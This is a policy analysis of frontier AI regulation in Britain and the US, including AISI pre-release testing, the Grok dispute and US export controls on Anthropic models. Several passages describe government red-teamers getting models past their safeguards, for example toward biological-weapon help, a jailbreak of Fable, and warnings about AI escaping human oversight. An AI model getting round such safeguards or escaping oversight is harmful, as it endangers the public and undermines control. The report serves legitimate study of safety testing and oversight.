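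A fast-moving technology favours principles because rules become outdated sooner. Having few developers also favours them, because the cost of writing a rule is spread over fewer companies. But this calculation leaves out the harm from getting the answer wrong. If a vague principle led one developer to skip a test that would have caught a dangerous model, the harm could far outweigh any savings on drafting.

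Another advantage of waiting is that the regulator can learn what compliance would cost firms. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a case where firms know these costs and the regulator does not. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator infers their costs from their actions before settling the requirement. This works best when firms that guessed wrong can adjust cheaply. It works less well when some firms are large relative to the market, because they will choose their early actions to influence the final standard. A leading AI developer might, for example, do less testing than it could afford, so that the regulator concludes that more would be impractical. The paper finds that rules are immune to this kind of posturing, although a large firm can still lobby over the text of a rule.

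### Can a principle be more certain than a rule?

*Rules and Principles* (2002), by John Braithwaite, the criminologist who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, sets out a theory that rules give more certainty than principles when an activity is simple, stable and doesn't involve huge sums of money, but that principles can give more when it is complex and changing and a great deal of money is at stake. People who prefer rules usually say that companies need to know where they stand, but if Braithwaite is right, that can sometimes be a reason to prefer principles.

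Tax law shows the problem with relying on rules alone. A wealthy taxpayer can pay advisers to design an arrangement that complies with every rule and still avoids the tax. The government writes another rule, the advisers find a way round it, and after some years the law is so long that even honest taxpayers can't be sure what it requires. *Making tax law more certain* (2003) describes Braithwaite's solution, in which the legislature would enact overarching principles, including one against tax avoidance, and a set of rules to help people apply them. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would bind.

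Developers could avoid AI rules in a similar way. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators could at first identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, but they note that developers can also reach the highest level of performance with better data and algorithms. A developer could therefore build an equally dangerous model while staying under a fixed computing limit. If the law instead covered any model capable of causing severe harm, and treated the limit as a guide, staying under it would not exempt the model.

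Rules and principles provide certainty about different things. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a developer can be confident that clever evasion will fail, but may be less sure that an honest effort to comply will be enough. That depends on companies and officials developing a shared understanding of what the principle means, which takes years of contact and a regulator that companies trust to be consistent.

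There is some evidence that inspectors can apply broad wording consistently. In *The Politics of Legalism*, a study of nursing home regulation, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found that inspectors did not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. They describe a paradox in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less so. When there are hundreds of precise rules, two inspectors might agree on whether a home has broken any one of them, but neither has time to check them all. Each therefore checks a different selection, and they may reach different verdicts on the same home.

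Nursing homes are very different from AI laboratories, but there is little other evidence. Decker's 2018 review for the UK government found limited empirical work that systematically examined the two approaches, and found that pure versions of either are rare. Regulators attach guidance to broad goals, often with "safe harbours" (methods that officials promise to accept), and write exceptions into detailed rules.

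### Starting broad and becoming specific

Schuett and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They propose starting with binding principles for frontier AI and adding detail as good practice emerges. One such principle would require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Before release, a developer could be required to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Officials would need powers to obtain information and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test the models and check whether developers had followed their own safety policies.

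The proposal calls for more detail in some requirements than in others. After reviewing nine safety practices, Schuett and colleagues conclude that lawmakers can already specify some requirements, such as the categories of information that developers should report about their models. They would leave methods for preventing misuse fairly open, because a technique that works on today's models may be replaced by a better one. They think even voluntary technical standards should avoid too much detail at this stage.

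The answer depends largely on what regulators can do. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and poor access to information, and that companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. They think regulators can still judge safety practices, but this requires that regulators already have, or soon acquire, some of the necessary skill. Where officials lack the knowledge, they can ask independent experts.

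This is plausible up to a point. An official who could not have designed a security test can still notice that one developer tested for a week and another for a day. An official who sees the work of every leading developer may also learn things that none of the developers knows. But a safety case is the company's own argument, based on evidence the company selected, and it takes considerable expertise to spot what is missing. If a regulator couldn't do that, a broad principle would in practice mean whatever the developer said it meant. Schuett and colleagues recognize this danger and say that regulators must build up capacity "urgently" and guard against becoming too close to the industry. A legislature that adopted the principle but put off funding the regulator would be following only part of their advice.

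They also assume that the companies can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, because there are only a few of them and they are rich. The assumption is reasonable for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but a small company with a very capable model might prefer a checklist.

### The argument for leaving the law alone

Some lawyers think legislators should do much less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that societies greet a new technology with wonder, then become frightened of it, then pass laws they didn't need. His examples include the printing press, elevators and ChatGPT. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024.

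Dickinson's alternative is to rely on existing general law. If a chatbot makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim can turn to defamation law. Fraud law still applies when the fraudster uses a deepfake. Judges can extend these principles case by case, once they know what has happened, whereas a legislature has to guess. Dickinson adds that large technology companies tend to shape laws written specifically for their industry, and that the details of such laws go out of date because agencies find them so laborious to update. In Dickinson's view, changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general".

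This argument works well for harms that are common, visible and limited in size. A court can compensate a person whom a chatbot has defamed, and other companies will learn from the case. Courts are much less useful when the first case might be a catastrophe, because the developer may not be able to pay for the damage and no payment would undo it. They also struggle when victims can't show which model was involved. Dickinson gives good reasons to doubt that legislators can predict AI's problems, but judges who wait for certainty will sometimes act too late.

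Dickinson's position does not support the use of threats either. He complains that agencies that find rulemaking too difficult turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable to the public. The general law he prefers is also binding. A duty to take reasonable care is a principle that applies to every company, whether or not a minister has mentioned it.

### Which arguments support threats

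The complaint that detailed rules go out of date supports broad wording, which a binding law can have. Similarly, the argument that companies know more than officials supports letting companies choose their methods, which a binding principle allows. Anderljung and colleagues stress how quickly AI safety standards will have to change, but they still expect governments to need powers to punish companies that break the standards, or to license frontier models.

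Threats have the advantage of speed. Powell needed only a speech, while a new statute can take years. This advantage is greatest when a danger appears suddenly and no existing law covers it. It shrinks once a statute is in place, because a regulator enforcing a broad duty can act on a new danger without new legislation.

Wu's point that officials can withdraw a threat also supports using threats, though less strongly. Even a law with an expiry date is harder to get rid of than a demand, which a minister can drop in an afternoon. How much this helps depends on whether officials do withdraw mistaken threats. Brito says Wu offers no evidence that they do, and suspects that regulators would rather protect their reputations.

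Even where these arguments succeed, they support threats only for a time. Wu would end the threats when the industry settles, but that test is hard to apply to AI. Brito objects that nobody can reliably tell a settled industry from a changing one, and frontier AI has shown no sign of settling since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If officials must wait for the industry to settle, the threats could last indefinitely, the outcome Cortez warns about. Officials could avoid having to decide whether the industry had settled by setting a fixed date for replacing the threat with a law or dropping it.

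Wu's theory also assumes that an agency already has legal powers and is choosing whether to use them or only threaten to. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI. The FTC could frighten 78 retailers with a letter because mislabelling clothes was already illegal. The FCC lacked the authority it was relying on, and its approach failed when Comcast challenged it. A government that followed Wu's advice on AI would therefore want a regulator with legal powers first, even if it hoped that the regulator would mostly issue warnings.

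## What has Britain obtained from AI developers by stating expectations?

Britain has obtained early access to many of the most advanced AI models, and developers have fixed flaws that British testers found. No law required developers to cooperate. But in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from those testers, and British ministers had no legal power to insist on seeing them.

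### Waiting for a law

In March 2023 the Conservative government set out five principles that it wanted existing regulators to apply to AI. It expected that, after a trial period, it would place regulators under a statutory duty to have regard to the principles. In February 2024 it put off a decision on the duty and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI.

The duty would have had little effect on frontier developers anyway, because no regulator was responsible for overseeing the building of general-purpose models. A bank that used a chatbot to reject loan applications would answer to the financial and data protection regulators, but a company that trained a model capable of helping someone make a weapon might answer to nobody until someone misused the model.

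The government recognised this problem in its February 2024 paper, which made a case for binding requirements on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It expected that every country would eventually have to legislate, but it wanted to understand the risks better first and set no date. The risks are hard to understand while the technology keeps changing, so the temporary approach stayed in place indefinitely, much as Cortez found with American medical software.

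Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) reproduces a November debate in which peers were still discussing what such a law should contain. One speaker recalled a Lords committee's call for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and urged ministers to keep any rules proportionate. Two years later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

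### What the testers found

AISI began work in November 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park that governments could test their models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for these tests. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused, a sanction that needs no legislation.

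Access later improved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. In a typical test, a developer lets the institute's specialists use a nearly finished model. The specialists try to get it to do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon, and tell the developer how they got past its safeguards. The developer can then fix the weakness before releasing the model.

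Developers have described some of these fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering changes, and others helped OpenAI train the software that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a way around them.

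These are real safety gains, although a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or how many a company's own staff would have found. The companies also had good reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to fear of a law. They got free testing from specialists with government expertise in weapons and hacking, and could tell customers that an outside body had examined the model.

The government gained early warning of AI risks. AISI found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, Constantin reports. On 29 November 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day, after Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,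 asked him about the risk of losing control of AI, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Without its work with developers, the institute would have had less evidence for its warning.

But the developer makes the final decision on a release, even if the institute warns against it. There is no well-known case of a company cancelling a release because the institute objected. Some objections may have succeeded in private, but outsiders can't count them.

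### The model that Britain did not see

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had vetted the model.

Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1, a model it designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on general sale. It offered the model to some American organisations through restricted programmes, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to others at home and abroad. Over the summer, the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of the model because of concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have been following the administration's wishes,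 or at least avoiding another dispute. But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time, so at least one American developer was able to cooperate with Britain.

The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That may well have been true, but it was a mild response to losing access to one of the world's most powerful models. A government that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to criticise it in public.

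Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The administration also wanted to ensure the systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

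*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The two cases may have had different causes, since the White House request became public only after the release of Mythos 5.1. In the second case, two governments wanted opposite things from the same companies, and the companies had much more to fear from the American government.

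The administration reversed its position about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption from the first report of the request. On 12 October the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Diplomacy may have helped bring about the reversal, but there is no sign that a threat of British legislation did.

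A law might not have prevented this. Suppose Parliament had required AISI to test every frontier model before anyone sold it in Britain. Anthropic was not yet offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it could lawfully have kept the model from AISI by staying out of the British market. The law would have given British customers some protection from an untested model, but it would not have helped the government find out what the model could do.

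### Grok and the power behind a demand

Ministers had more legal backing when they confronted X, Elon Musk's social network, in January 2026. Users were asking Grok, the network's AI chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and X was displaying the results. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, it can ask a court to block the service.

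The dispute moved quickly:

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users |
| 9 | X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers; the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she would support Ofcom if it decided to block X |
| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation; Kendall said the government would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent |
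| 14–15 | X said it had stopped Grok on the network from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing; Ofcom welcomed the change and kept its investigation open |

X first restricted making the images to paying users, which the prime minister's office called insulting. The company made the larger change within three days of the formal investigation opening. Narayan, the AI minister, later said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and to have had Britain's position "upheld in practice".

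Britain can't take all the credit, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The images were also public and very hard to defend, whereas Anthropic's decision not to show a model to AISI harmed nobody directly, and few voters would have heard of it. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of legal powers. But those powers let Ofcom set a deadline and investigate what X had done, and AISI could do neither with Anthropic.

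The Online Safety Act applied to X because people share content there, but it did not cover every chatbot. Ofcom said in February that this prevented it from investigating images made with the standalone version of Grok in the same way, even though the same company offered similar technology through both products.

### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that, under a voluntary system, a developer can still withhold a model, keep quiet about an incident or ignore officials' doubts about safety. The committee has a Labour chair and Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition.

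It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The right-hand column below sets out what Britain was mainly relying on instead.

| Gap | What Britain relied on in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks |
| 2. Statutory powers to get access to models | Developers' willingness to share them with AISI |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | AISI's tests, where a developer allows them |
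| 4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | AISI's advice on good practice |
| 5. Evidence of safety before release | Whatever evidence the developer chooses to provide |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | Requests to report incidents |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | The AI minister's request not to release uncontrolled systems |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Developers' own decisions about publishing model weights |
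| 9. Liability and redress | General law, such as negligence and data protection |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

In the first eight rows, the outcome depends largely on what the developer decides. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, several developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

Some of the gaps have to be closed together. A power to halt a release is of little use if officials don't have access to the model, and access alone doesn't let them stop a release they think is dangerous. Mandatory incident reporting is more useful on its own, because the government could warn hospitals or banks even if it had no other power over the developer.

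The committee does not think any single measure would be enough. It suggests five approaches that might have to work together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### Why ministers fear a British law

The government's reply starts from the fact that most frontier developers are abroad. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. According to Constantin, Reynolds also said that a country with AI rules but no AI companies is no better off than one with the companies but without the rules. If a law drove the leading developers away, Britain would have strict rules but no say over the models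 everyone else was using.

Britain would also lose access to those models. The Cabinet Office says two pilots with frontier AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities across government systems. Attackers use AI too, and Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Without the newest models, Britain might have to defend itself with older tools than its attackers have.

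Constantin reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. A developer can now show AISI an embarrassing weakness because AISI cannot punish the developer. If the same information could lead a regulator to block a product, the developer's lawyers might advise it to show AISI as little as possible. Parliament could forbid AISI from passing test results to the regulator, but then the regulator might have to act without the best evidence.

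A British law would also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more of these models, which are difficult to control once released. Narayan has said such models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

Companies sometimes keep products out of places where the law worries them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain and the United States in March 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had raised concerns. This partly supports Reynolds's fear, though the EU did get the product about four months later, after Google had changed its privacy protections.

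Britain's access was already insecure, which weakens the argument that a law would endanger it. The American export ban, the release of Mythos 5.1 without a British test and the White House request all came when Britain had no frontier AI law. The argument therefore depends on how much a law would add to the risk. If AISI would miss one new model in ten under the present arrangements and two in ten under a law, the law would account for one missed model in ten, and Parliament could weigh that loss against what the law would achieve. These numbers are invented, but ministers would need some estimate of this kind to show that the loss would be too great.

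Whether developers would leave also depends on which law Parliament passes. Reynolds rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, one of the more demanding options. A law protecting whistleblowers would not require a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, so it would give a developer much less reason to leave.

Some of the companies are within Britain's reach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Britain can protect employees at these sites who report dangers. It can also set conditions on products. Byrne, replying to Reynolds, said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

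The loss-of-access argument is strongest against a British law that demands far more than American or European law and that British officials would enforce alone, and much weaker against a duty that developers already meet elsewhere. If a company must report serious incidents to California, sending a similar report to the British government would be a small extra burden.

### Has the threat to legislate stayed credible?

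By autumn 2026, developers had heard two governments talk about binding requirements, but neither had produced a bill. Ministers then sent several different signals in less than three months.

In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at the Labour Party conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the country lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made developing a frontier language model illegal.

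Lawyers disputed that account. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid it to build the model. It can also train the model abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

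On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would publish a list of areas where the government wanted progress. The list appeared that day in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during model development, and that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It hoped that its work with developers could later inform formal technical standards, but wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The document therefore helps developers that want to know what good practice looks like, without giving reluctant ones much reason to adopt it.

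On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wanted international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Byrne asked him whether the companies would accept such principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company can support government intervention in general and still object to a particular inspection.

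Six days later Reynolds rejected mandatory testing. In the economic model described earlier, a developer's incentive to comply depends on how much its refusal would raise the probability of a law. Suppose a testing law would cost a developer £100m. If the developer believed in 2024 that refusing to cooperate would raise the probability of that law from 40% to 60%, cooperation was worth up to £20m. If it believed after Reynolds's interview that refusing would raise the probability only from 5% to 8%, cooperation was worth £3m. These figures are invented, but it is hard to dispute that the interview weakened the incentive to cooperate. By explaining the government's reluctance, Reynolds also showed companies that they could discourage legislation by mentioning that they might leave.

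Some threat of legislation remains. A serious accident could change ministers' minds within days, and backbenchers are pressing for a law. The government has also acted against other technology companies, banning the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent and announcing a ban on social media for under-16s. Developers have good reason to believe ministers' threats over visible harms that anger voters, but much less reason to believe a threat over the testing of an unreleased model.

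AISI went on testing models through 2025 and 2026 even as the promised bill failed to appear and the threat of legislation weakened, which suggests that many developers valued the tests for their own sake. This is good news for routine testing, but it also means ministers can't assume that the companies would give up something costly, such as a profitable release, for the same reasons.

### What the cyber bill would make binding

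The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create binding duties, but mostly for organisations that attackers might target. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that broke the rules would face larger fines.

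If an AI agent broke into a water company's systems, the water company would have to report the attack. The agent's developer would not have to report it merely because it had built the model, although a developer that ran a large data centre in Britain could have duties as the data centre's operator.

In its October resilience plans, the government said it would explore changes to the bill and the wider regime to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight. It also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which are incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. The government planned further work on these measures with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and none was yet a duty.

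The bill's new rules did not automatically cover government services either. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably made possible, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should.

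## How has the US government pressed AI developers without a safety statute, and what limits it?

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. But most leading developers are American companies, and officials can press them using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later the White House got OpenAI to hold back a new model without using any law.

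### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. The order expressly did not authorise the government to require a licence to release a model.

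Two Anthropic models worried officials before the framework was ready. Anthropic first offered Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a select group of users. It then released Fable, which Fortune (2026) describes as a version for general use with the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards. On 11 June, a few days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, concerned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

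Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks earlier. According to the White House, they did so after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

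At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 in the United States or abroad. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban also applied to allies. Trump refused when Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption, although AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

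Lutnick's letter was a formal order, so Anthropic risked prosecution if it ignored it. The company obeyed but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a flaw in its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

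Commerce then lifted the controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them. He listed three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

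The government did get Anthropic to change its product. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens what users ask for, and said it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to this technique, and attackers can try other jailbreaks. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic found that less capable models could reproduce Amazon's results, so fixing Fable may have done little to reduce what a hacker could do.

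### What OpenAI did when officials asked

On 25 June news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials cited security. The request had no evident legal basis, and Trump's order had disclaimed any power to require a licence.

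OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners. The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because an official who approves customers can veto them. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

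Over the next two weeks, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

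Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. The official seems to be right about the law. But Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also just seen a rival lose two models at 90 minutes' notice, so it had reason to fear a sanction even if officials never mentioned one.

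Fear may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had reportedly begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. Cooperating also caused OpenAI fairly little disruption. It delayed a new product by 13 days, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time officials had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

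After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, lawyers could see that the order fitted poorly with the law it relied on. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the main regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not mention cybersecurity, which officials had given as their main concern.

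It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its chatbot. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a French colleague may have exported it to France. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not the model's code or weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export regulations don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

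Commerce could argue that access alone can transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. This could justify blocking answers about hacking, but it is harder to see how it justifies preventing a Canadian from using the model for unrelated tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

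The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge little time to rule. Anthropic got its models back faster by negotiating than it probably could have by suing. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

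### Why critics call it licensing

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the June restrictions as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The group does not object to the government blocking dangerous models, but it wants Congress to set mandatory standards and a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model that fails them. Anthropic similarly said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute.

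The critics' main complaint is that nobody knew the criteria. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had tested them all against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. In an ordinary licensing system, an applicant could look up most of this. The letter that ended the dispute did not provide this information. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing the controls, guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal, and set no standard for the rest of the industry.

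This makes it hard for a developer to prepare. Suppose its next model can find the same software flaws as Fable. If the government had published a threshold, the developer could test the model against it and add safeguards before launch. After June, it would have to guess whether officials had objected to Fable's abilities, the jailbreak, the foreign customers or Anthropic's behaviour. One of Axios's sources thought an "attitude fix" might be enough if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak. An anonymous remark is weak evidence of policy, but a developer's attitude would be a worrying criterion for a safety decision.

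The administration had serious reasons for acting. Officials feared that hostile governments or criminals would use the models to hack computer systems, and the suspected Chinese access to Mythos made that danger less hypothetical. The voluntary framework was not due until August. In a Politico report quoted by IAPP, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, which is at least the start of a consistent standard.

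By this account, officials tried persuasion first, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise, but then skipped the middle steps of their enforcement pyramid, going from Jassy's phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Officials also can't easily defend the secrecy on security grounds. Publishing the hacking tests might help an attacker, but they could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal without that risk.

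Some of the president's allies also had doubts. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access to America's best models could undercut Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Biden administration had also obtained voluntary commitments in 2023. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

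The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates are in an awkward order because the auditors should be in place a month before the standards. An auditor can use January to learn how a company works. But if the contract signed in December settles what the auditor may examine, the company will have had a large say in its own audit before the minimum standards exist.

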